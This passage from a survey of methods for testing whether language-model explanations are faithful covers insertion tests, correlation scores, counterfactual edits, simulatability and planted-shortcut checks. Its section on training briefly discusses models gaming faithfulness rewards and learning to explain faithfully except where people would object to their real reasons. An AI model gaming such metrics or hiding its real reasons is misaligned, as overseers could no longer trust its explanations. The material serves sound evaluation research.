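An explanation that copies out the whole input will contain the inserted word, so it will always pass the test. Siegel and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2024, and their results for Llama 2 suggest that it matters in practice. The explanations left out 29% to 46% of the words that had changed an answer on e-SNLI, and 24% to 32% on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. The lower figures on ECQA may not mean that its explanations are more faithful, because they tend to be long and repeat much of the question, and they mentioned words that had made no difference almost as often as words that had.

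The test also measures only whether the predicted label changes, not how much the probabilities change. A rise in a label's probability from 49% to 51% can therefore count as a change, while a rise from 1% to 49% does not.

Their correlational counterfactual test, or CCT, deals with both problems:

CCT = corr(E, I)

E is 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. I measures how far the label probabilities moved:

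I = ½ × Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

where P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion and the sum covers all labels. For "greyish", I is 0.94 and E is 0. A high correlation requires explanations to mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. The CCT was between 0.14 and 0.41 on e-SNLI and between 0.04 and 0.08 on ECQA, which reverses the order from the first test.

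The order of the answer and the explanation also mattered. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 70B scored 0.41 when it answered first and 0.30 when it explained first. Its accuracy was also about 11 points lower when it explained first.

The CCT needs the probability of each label, which companies with closed models don't always provide. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues proposed the phi-CCT, which replaces I with a 1 if the top label changed and a 0 if it stayed the same. This brings back the problem with the change from 49% to 51%, but the problem seems to matter little on average. Across their models, datasets and prompts, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original insertion test.

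Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher makes 200 insertions and gets these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Answer stays the same | 36 | 144 | 180 |

The original test uses only the top row and gives 12/20 = 0.60. With a and b for the two cells in the top row and c and d for those in the bottom row, the phi-CCT is

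phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = (1,728 − 288) / √(20 × 180 × 48 × 152) ≈ 0.28

A third score, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a detector of influential words. Its hit rate is the share of answer-changing words that it mentions, here 0.60. Its false alarm rate is the share of the other words that it mentions, here 36/180 = 0.20. A model that writes longer explanations usually raises both rates. Siegel and colleagues therefore run each model with no instruction about length and with four instructions that range from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for each, join the outermost points to the corners of the graph, and measure the area underneath. An area of 0.5 means that the explanations contain no information about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect. If there is only one point, the area is

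(1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.60 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.70

An explanation that copies everything has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1, so it gets 0.5.

### Why rare changes favour short explanations

Suppose someone asks the same model for shorter explanations, and these mention 7 of the 20 words that changed the answer and 9 of the 180 that did not.

| Explanations | Original test | phi-CCT | F-AUROC from one point | phi-CCT if half of the insertions change the answer |
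|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Short | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The short explanations leave out most of the influential words but have the higher correlation. Since only a tenth of the insertions change the answer, even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms. The long explanations contain three false alarms for every hit, and the short ones contain 1.3. In the last column, the hit rates and false alarm rates are the same, but 100 of the 200 insertions change the answer. There are then fewer false alarms per hit, and the long explanations have the higher correlation.

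Siegel and colleagues found this pattern in real results, where the correlations made Qwen2.5-72B look more faithful when it wrote concisely. The effect was strongest on ComVE, a task of identifying which of two sentences goes against common sense, where only 1.4% of the insertions changed the model's answer. That percentage depends largely on which words the researchers insert. They kept the most natural-sounding 20% of the random insertions in 2024 and 5% in 2025, so comparing correlations from the two papers would be unwise.

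F-AUROC doesn't depend on how common the changes are, and it gives a model credit for being able to write explanations of different lengths. The two invented points together give an area of 0.72. F-AUROC is probably the best of the three scores for comparing models, and it needs no label probabilities. But it requires five times as many explanations and has some of the same limitations as the other scores. All three check only whether the explanation contains the inserted word or a form of it, so they miss synonyms and ignore what the explanation says about the word. The random insertions are all adjectives and adverbs, so they can't show whether the model's explanations are faithful about nouns such as "guitar" and "banjo".

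### Turning the explanation into a new input

NLI explanations often state a relation between two things, and researchers can test whether the model's predictions agree with that relation. A T5 model labeled one e-SNLI pair neutral and generated the explanation that people talking doesn't mean they are having a chat. Atanasova and colleagues gave the two halves of this explanation back to the model as a premise, "People are talking", and a hypothesis, "They are having a chat". The model predicted entailment, which contradicts its explanation.

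This test resembles a sufficiency test for free text, but each half of the explanation must be a complete sentence. The researchers could build an input from the explanation for 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI test pairs, and the label changed for 17% to 24% of those.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, keep the premise and rewrite the hypothesis according to the explanation:

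| Original label | What the explanation states | Change to the hypothesis | Label that should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A is the same as B | replace one with the other | entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | replace one with the other | entailment |
| Neutral | A does not imply B | write one version with A and one with B | entailment for A, neutral for B |

If "the dog is an animal" explains why a premise entails "the dog is barking at the girl", the premise should also entail "the animal is barking at the girl". The score is

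FTC = 1 − d(model's label probabilities for the new hypothesis, expected label)

where d is a distance. The simplest version of d is 0 if the model gives the expected label and 1 if it doesn't. Other versions take account of how confident the model is.

The rule for contradictions can give the wrong label, as the guitar pair shows. If the explanation is that a guitar is not a banjo, the new hypothesis is "a man playing guitar on the floor", and under the rule the label should become "entailment". But the man in the premise is on a stage, so the correct label is still "contradiction", and an accurate model fails the test. The rule depends on the stated reason being enough to explain the label by itself, which Sia and colleagues list as one of their assumptions. People who give a one-sentence reason rarely mean that it is sufficient, and it isn't obvious that a model's explanation should have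 to be.

Rewriting the hypothesis is also harder than it sounds. If the hypothesis is "the boy is outside" and the explanation is that a tire swing is usually installed outside, simple substitution produces "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues had a language model, GPT-Neo, do the rewriting after showing it 20 examples for each label. (In their main experiments the premise was a photo instead of a caption, to avoid simple word overlap with the new hypothesis.)

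To check the score, the researchers collected rewrites written by people and compared the model's labels for these rewrites with human labels. If the score works, it should be higher where the model and the people agree. Versions of the score reached between 0.58 and 0.75 on a scale where chance gives 0.5, and several of these results were not statistically significant. The researchers had also removed the cases where people disagreed with the label that the logic predicted. With those cases included, the results were negative.

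### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use attributions to test free-text explanations. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to writing the explanation:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token for the model's answer.
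2. Divide by the total size of all the values, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, so that strong and weak predictions are on the same scale.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results to get one number per input token.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.

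Suppose only the words "guitar", "banjo" and "floor" affect the model's answer on the guitar pair, with shares of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. If the model's explanation is about the instruments, the words' shares in producing the explanation might be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which gives a CC-SHAP of 0.99. If the explanation is about where the man is, the shares might be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, which gives 0.23.

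CC-SHAP doesn't require inserting words into the input and searching for them in the explanation, but it takes about four minutes per example. It also doesn't measure what the explanation means. The same two input words could contribute in the same proportions to "a guitar is not a banjo" and "a guitar is a kind of banjo", although only the first is a reason for a contradiction. Because each word gets a single number, CC-SHAP can't show whether the model compared the two words or used them separately.

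Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, or whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model might use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and the outputs could still match. They conclude that judging whether an explanation is faithful requires examining the inside of the model, and that even then it is unclear how much the processes of answering and explaining would have to share.

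Failing a test is more informative than passing one, which does not prove an explanation faithful. When the word "greyish" changes the answer but the explanation attributes the answer to the sweeping, the explanation has left out a cause, regardless of how the model's parameters produce the answer.

They also ran the published tests on the same 11 models, and the tests often disagreed widely. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of examples that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some tests examine explanations written after the answer and others examine reasoning written before it, so the results could differ this much even if every test were sound. The models were also poor at the task. Without step-by-step reasoning, their accuracy on e-SNLI was between 21% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that is more or less guessing may have no good reason to give for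 its answer.

### Explanations in the form of an edited input

A model can also explain its answer with a counterfactual, by editing the input so that it would have answered differently. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, check such explanations in three steps:

1. The model labels the original text.
2. The same model edits the text as little as possible so that its own label would change.
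3. The model labels the edited text.

The score is the share of edits that work:

flip rate = 1/N × Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

where f is the model's label, xᵢ is the original text, x′ᵢ is the edited one, and the bracket counts as 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they don't.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on e-SNLI and film reviews. When the models edited the text, the larger ones changed their own answers more often. In one version of the prompt, the model first had to name the words behind its answer and then edit those. Its edits were smaller and more plausible, because they fell more often on words that people had marked, but less faithful, because they changed the answer less often. The researchers think that the prompt pushed the models towards words that look like evidence.

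On NLI, a model can get a high flip rate without revealing anything about itself. If it answers "contradiction" for the guitar pair, it can replace the hypothesis with a copy of the premise, and the label will almost certainly become "entailment". The flip rate therefore needs a second score for the size of the edit, such as

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

If we count edits to the hypothesis in words, copying the premise takes five edits and gives a closeness of 0.38. Changing only "banjo" to "guitar" and "floor" to "stage" takes two and gives 0.71.

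A closeness of 0.71 may still be far from the best possible, because a single change might have been enough. There are too many possible sentences to find the smallest edit that changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by replacing ordinary text with tasks that each had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The models predicted income, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts, such as a person's age and education. The researchers could therefore run the model on every input and look up the nearest one with a different answer.

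The seven models could make edits that changed their answers or edits that were small, but rarely both. Without instructions about size, OpenAI's o3 changed its own answer every time, but its edits were larger than necessary by 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance on the three tasks. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it often set every feature to its maximum. When told to make the smallest edit, the models usually made edits too small to change their answers. On the income task, the average share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable answers don't explain these failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91% of its failed edits on that task also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

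These sizes may not carry over to NLI, where changing one word can reverse the label. But because of the trade-off, a flip rate is hard to interpret without a measure of edit size. Mayne and colleagues also insist on checking the edited input in a new conversation, because the earlier answer could influence the new one. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) notes that a test of this kind is sound only for deterministic models. If a model sometimes changes its label on an unchanged input, the researcher should measure how often that happens and compare it with the flip rate.

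### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation of one answer should help people predict others. This is the idea behind simulatability, and it is the basis of the most encouraging result so far. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave a second model, the predictor, a question, the first model's answer to it and a related question. The predictor had to guess the first model's answer to the related question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The normalized gain is

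NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The predictor sees the answer both with and without the explanations, so an explanation that only reveals the label does not increase the gain.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five predictors. The gains were 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. The seven datasets were tables about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas, which the researchers turned into sentences. None was an NLI or paraphrase dataset. The related questions were other rows that differed in at most two features, so the changes were more natural than random adjectives.

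Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women were swapped, it steered the car into the men.

Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, so a gain doesn't have to come from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanations with ones from models of other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain, which is good evidence that they contain some private information. But the other models' explanations still achieved about nine tenths of the gain, so most of it seems to come from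 reasons another capable model could have guessed.

A version for NLI would need related pairs. SNLI has some, since each worker wrote three hypotheses for the same photo. But a good predictor could probably guess most of the model's labels on such pairs without any explanation. If it were right 95% of the time, only five points would be left to gain, and the normalized score would be very noisy. Pairs like those in PAWS, or the one about the judge and the actor, would be better, because a model that ignores word order makes mistakes on them that its explanation ought to help predict.

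### Using the scores to choose and train explanations

Faithfulness scores can be used to get better explanations, most simply by selecting the ones that score highest. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked explanations that models had written for example questions and put the top ones into the prompt. On six benchmarks, including e-SNLI, this improved accuracy only slightly on average and sometimes reduced it. The two scores they used for ranking often disagreed about which explanations to choose. The experiment is an odd test of faithfulness, though, because it used questions that the models had got wrong and had them write new explanations for the correct answers instead of their own.

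Training a model on these tests is riskier, because the model can learn whatever raises the score. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on the original insertion test could learn to repeat the whole input. Training on the CCT or phi-CCT prevents this, but a model might learn to discuss only adjectives and adverbs, since those are the words the test inserts.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to explain their answers more faithfully, on e-SNLI and a dataset of questions about social situations. In this method, the model writes many explanations and learns from the ones that are rewarded. The reward was 1 if an explanation mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

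This reward would fail on the invented table of 200 insertions. The model would earn 12 + 144 = 156 points, while a model that never mentioned an inserted word would earn 180. The researchers therefore balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that never mentions an inserted word then earns half of the points and shows no correlation.

After training, the phi-CCT for random insertions was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. (The paper also reports results for hints such as "my teacher believes the answer is A", but the figures for two different kinds of training are identical to three decimals, so one set may be a mistake.) Training the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a word had changed their answer also worked, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. Although these models could detect a word's influence, they still failed to mention the words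 in their explanations and often wrote that the word had no effect.

The trained models' explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word. Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models had learned to copy the input. Before training, the researchers labelled which insertions changed each model's answer, and they did not update these labels as the models changed. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the models' answers moving towards the old labels. The researchers did not measure how far the answers moved, or whether the models became worse at the tasks.

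*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses simulatability as the training signal instead. A second model reads the original question, answer and explanation and predicts the answer to a changed question. This avoids searching for a particular word, but the reward depends on what the second model can infer.

In either case, training can only reward honesty about influences researchers think to test. Llama's training on random words carried over weakly to hints about the answer, with a phi-CCT of 0.18, and Qwen's did not carry over. Siegel and colleagues worry most about training on faithfulness together with human approval, because a model could then learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would object to its real reasons.

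## Checking that the score itself works

To test whether a score can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, researchers need examples of both. These are hard to find because, as Anthropic pointed out on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly. Researchers therefore create cases where they know at least part of the right answer.

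### Comparing with random explanations

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began with a film review for which two scores ranked four explanations. The best explanation by one score was the worst by the other, and vice versa. To decide which scores to trust, they introduced diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

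Diagnosticity is how often a faithfulness score rates the more faithful of two explanations of the same answer higher. A perfect score has a diagnosticity of 1, and choosing at random gives 0.5. Nobody knows for certain which explanation is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues use pairs in which they consider one very likely to be. That explanation comes from an attribution method, and the other gives every word a random number. They then calculate the share of pairs in which the score rates the attribution method's explanation as more faithful.

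They tested six scores on two sets of film reviews and one of news articles, with 8,000 pairs of explanations for each dataset and model. The table shows the averages.

| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (whether the probability rises as more important words are added) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
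| Correlation of attributions with the effect of deleting each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and need few model runs. The bottom row looks worse than it should because ties count as failures, and ties are common because deleting one word rarely changes the label. Counting each tie as half would raise the BERT figure to at most 54%, which is still close to useless. Scores based on label changes also depend on the model's default answer. If an NLI model answers "neutral" when the input is empty, deleting words may never change a neutral answer, even when the explanation is good.

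The test relies on the assumption that attribution methods give more faithful explanations than random numbers do. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption is wrong with probability at most ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. For example, if a score picks the more faithful explanation 80% of the time, but the random explanation is the more faithful one in 10% of the pairs, the measured value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

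ε is unknown and may not be small. Two of the six attribution methods in the test average the numbers for each word. In Atanasova and colleagues' test on e-SNLI, this step left gradient times input no better than random for BERT. If both methods were no better than random here, even a perfect score would reach only 4/6 + 2/6 × 1/2 ≈ 83%, and the 77% for comprehensiveness might then be close to the maximum.

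A bigger problem is that many irrelevant properties also separate real explanations from random ones. If attribution methods tend to choose nouns, a score that counted the nouns among the top words would do well on this test without running the model. Leave-one-out and LIME also find important words by removing words, so a score that removes words is biased toward these two methods. High diagnosticity is therefore only a minimum requirement, though low diagnosticity is a good reason to reject a score.

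The values don't transfer between papers either. Zhao and Aletras found 39% for a normalized version of comprehensiveness, about half the figure above for the ordinary version. In their results, diagnosticity also varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so anyone who relies on a score for NLI should measure its diagnosticity on NLI pairs.

### Changing what the model believes

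Random numbers can pass for an attribution, but random words can't pass for a free-text explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore create false explanations by changing what a model believes. They call the result causal diagnosticity:

1. Make two copies of a model. Edit one so that it believes Rihanna is a researcher, and the other so that it believes she is a lawyer.
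2. Ask both whether Rihanna is a singer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation that fits each copy, such as "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer."
4. Score both explanations on the first copy. The score gets 1 point if it prefers the explanation that fits this copy, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Average over all questions.

In the main experiments, the edit is a statement in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava also tried a method that changes the model's weights, and found no significant differences except on fact-checking.

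The tests covered CC-SHAP, simulatability and four scores based on changing the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replaces it with dots, adding mistakes inserts errors into it, and paraphrasing rewords it. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the answer's probability should fall after the first three changes but not after paraphrasing. Each table cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. The overall score comes from comparing every pair of scores on each task and model.

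| Score | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 | 29 |
| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 | 18 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 | 13 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 | 12 |
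| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 | 8 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 | 5 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 | 3 |

Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edits had worked by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. An edited model's perplexity should be lower on its own explanation than on the other one. This was true in nearly all fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. They call the analogy results unreliable, so CC-SHAP's 0.94 means little. Without the analogies, filler tokens still ranks first in five of the six remaining columns.

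The perplexity check also reveals a weakness in the test. On fact-checking, choosing the less surprising explanation would have been right almost every time, more often than any faithfulness score was. The filler tokens score may therefore do well partly because it reacts to explanations that contradict the prompt.

Simulatability's results near 0.50 can be explained by the setup of this version, in which a second model has to predict the first model's answer to the same question. Both explanations in the example begin with "No", so they help the second model equally and the result is a tie. Predicting answers to related questions, as in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, would avoid this.

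Zaman and Srivastava also compared scores based on changes in probability with versions that check only whether the label changes. For Qwen on fact-checking, the result for filler tokens fell from 0.83 with probabilities to 0.50 with labels. Probabilities also did better in most of the other comparisons, though often only slightly.

The test can't cover every score for free-text explanations. In insertion tests, the model must write a new explanation after each change to the input, so these tests can't score a pair of prepared explanations. Correlations such as the phi-CCT can only be computed over a whole dataset, so they can't rank two explanations of one answer.

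None of the four tasks is NLI, but an NLI version would be easy to build with a made-up word. Suppose the premise is "a man playing a blicket" and the hypothesis is "a man playing a drum". One prompt defines a blicket as a kind of banjo, and the other as a kind of flute. Both copies should answer "contradiction", but each has a different correct explanation. Because the model has no earlier associations with the word, the edit is less likely to fail as it did for capital cities.

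### Planting a rule in the training data

Another way to know what a model relies on is to teach it a rule. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Add examples with the shortcut to a real dataset, making it 20% larger. Build a separate test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
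3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Check that the first model gets close to 100% on the shortcut test set while the second stays at chance.
5. Apply each attribution method to the first model.
6. Count how many of the planted tokens are among the method's top k, where k is the number of planted tokens, and how far down the ranking one has to go to find all of them.

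The experiments used BERT and an LSTM on two sets of film reviews and a set of comments labelled for toxicity. The models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on every shortcut test set, while the others scored 50%. Accuracy on the original data fell by at most 0.6 points. Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Details such as whether a method explains the probability or the raw class score could make a large difference.

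Researchers can also use the models from this experiment to test the score itself. They know the correct explanation, which is the planted tokens, and can make wrong ones by marking other words. A working score should rate the correct explanation higher than a wrong one almost every time.

It is easy to misjudge the correct explanation for one of the shortcuts. Two tokens always occur together in the shortcut test set, and their order determines the label. A model could get 100% by looking only at which token comes first, so the accuracy check doesn't prove that it uses both. Bastings and colleagues made it less likely that a model would rely on one token by also putting single tokens into ordinary training examples without changing the labels.

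For sentence pairs, a better rule forces the model to compare the texts. A researcher could insert one of two made-up words into each text and label the pair "entailment" if the words are the same and "contradiction" if they differ. Neither word alone predicts the label. Some training pairs should contain a made-up word in only one text and keep their original label, so that the model learns what to do when a deletion test removes the other. Each test pair's original label should differ from the planted one. Otherwise, deleting both made-up words might leave the answer unchanged, and the correct explanation would get a poor comprehensiveness score.

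Planted tokens are easy to detect, since nothing else in the data looks like them and the rule has no exceptions. Missing them is a serious failure, but a method that finds them may still miss a weak cue like "outdoors".

### Artificial languages

Jumelet and Zuidema go further and make the whole dataset artificial to test interaction methods. In their simplest language, a string of up to 20 symbols is correct if its first two symbols are identical, and the rest is random. They make incorrect strings by changing one of the first two symbols, then train a small LSTM until it classifies every string correctly. The LSTM has to compare the first two symbols to do this, so the task resembles a very simple form of paraphrase identification.

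An interaction method should therefore give its highest score to that pair. Jumelet and Zuidema rank each symbol's interactions with all the others and record where the right partner comes, from 0 for last to 1 for first. Random scores would average about 0.5. Most of the methods replace symbols, so the researchers tried several replacements:

| Interaction method | Symbols from correct strings | Symbols from incorrect strings | Zeros |
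|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Group ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Every method gets a perfect result with at least one replacement, but none does with zeros, a common default. The plain Hessian, which uses second derivatives at the input itself and needs no replacement, gets 0.93.

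The second language consists of nested round and square brackets, and each bracket's correct partner is the one that matches it. Using zeros as replacements again gave poor results, between 0.47 and 0.68. Group ablation and both Shapley indices gave perfect or nearly perfect results when each bracket was replaced with the other type, but ordinary words have no such counterpart. Replacements sampled to fit the remaining brackets did almost as well (0.96 to 0.99), and a masked language model might provide similar replacements for natural language.

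The results did not carry over to a real task. Jumelet and Zuidema took a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. Replacing words with zeros gave some of the best results, at 0.70 to 0.75 for group ablation and the Shapley indices. Group ablation fell to 0.49 when the replacements were words sampled from a large collection of books. Either the ranking from the artificial languages doesn't apply to RoBERTa, or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than the researchers assumed. They can't tell which, because they don't know which interactions the model actually uses for real sentences.

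The same problem limits every test with a planted rule. Still, the Shapley indices recovered a comparison between two symbols under both kinds of sampled replacement, while Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each failed under one. It makes sense to check the replacement on a planted rule before using either of these two methods on sentence pairs.

### Training on random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, remove the rule. They train BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with random labels. The models have nothing to learn and perform at chance. Over many examples, the top word of an explanation should therefore be equally likely to appear in any position, and explanations should not favour any kind of token.

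The researchers measured how far the explanations were from this even spread, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for no bias and 1 for the maximum. They tried six attribution methods and trained each model ten times. For the strings of full stops and commas, the position bias was:

| Attribution method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
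| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. Across the three artificial datasets, ModernBERT tended to have less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens.

A steady preference on such data could come partly from the model rather than from a fault in the explanation method. A model that has learned nothing useful may still respond slightly more to the first token of its input, and a faithful explanation would then point there. Differences between methods on the same model are better evidence of a fault, since a quirk of the model should affect all of the methods.

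Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the plain gradient's bias. On strings of punctuation marks, both scores were close to zero for all six methods. These scores are arguably right, because no word matters much to a model that always gives roughly the same probabilities. But a biased method then scores no worse than an unbiased one, so removal tests on a badly trained model are of little use for judging the explanations.

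Kamp and colleagues also used a real task, detecting statements about causes. Each text consisted of three sentences with the same label, and the dataset included all six possible orders. If position didn't matter, the top word would be in the first, second and last sentence a third of the time each. In BERT's explanations, it was in the last sentence more often than that, especially for texts without causal statements.

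The test is even simpler with paraphrase data, because swapping the two questions never changes the correct label. If the model gives the same probability in both orders but the attributions move from one question to the other, the explanation method probably has a position bias. This doesn't work for NLI, where swapping the premise and the hypothesis can change the label.

### Agreement between methods

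When nobody knows the right explanation, one might trust an explanation that several methods agree on. The underlying assumption, which Kamp and colleagues mention in their 2024 study of e-SNLI, is that explanations faithful to the same model should agree with each other. The 2025 experiments give it some support, because for each of the six combinations of artificial dataset and model, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the most biased.

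In the same results, however, the least biased method on the strings of full stops and commas was Integrated Gradients for BERT and LIME for ModernBERT. For each model, only the plain gradient differed more from the other methods, so discarding the two most unusual methods would have discarded the least biased one.

Methods can also agree because they tend to pick the same kinds of words. The 2024 study found that methods which tended to pick similar kinds of words, such as nouns or punctuation, agreed more with each other. Two methods that both favor nouns will often pick the same noun, whether or not the model used it.

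*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, from October 2026, compares agreement between attribution methods with measured effects. The researchers split the internal activity of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to rank 116 of the features by their importance to this network. Then they changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

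The three methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative.

This comparison is not quite fair to the methods, because they explained the small network while the researchers measured effects on GPT-2's next word. The network and GPT-2 may use the features differently, so a method could be entirely faithful to the network and still fail. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one task.

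But a second part of the experiment supports the point about agreement without relying on a fair comparison. When the researchers replaced the small network with a linear classifier, the three methods became mathematically identical and so agreed perfectly, but their correlation with the size of the effects was still only 0.26. Agreement that follows from the formulas is not evidence about the model, and methods with related formulas will always agree to some extent for this reason.

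The researchers also edited sentences in ways that had known effects. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the methods were fairly good at identifying the changed features (0.79, where chance is 0.5). When they deleted the only sentiment word, the methods scored 0.52. Planted-cue tests may therefore overrate the methods, since an NLI model can also base its answer on something that is missing.

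### A checklist for NLI and paraphrase studies

- **Random explanations.** Score several for every sentence pair, and report how often the score prefers the real explanation, with ties counted as half. If the result is near 0.5, the score can't support any conclusion about that model and dataset.
- **Shuffled explanations.** Keep a method's numbers but reassign them to other words in the same pair. This preserves the spread of the numbers, which affects scores like infidelity. Then shuffle only among words of the same class, so that nouns swap with nouns. If the real explanation no longer wins, its advantage came from preferring certain kinds of words.
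- **A planted cue.** Train a copy of the model on a rule that links a word in one text to a word in the other, and confirm that it follows the rule. The score should prefer an explanation that marks both words to one that marks two others.
- **Several scores.** Show where comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the methods differently. For free-text explanations, add a score that doesn't depend on searching for an inserted word.
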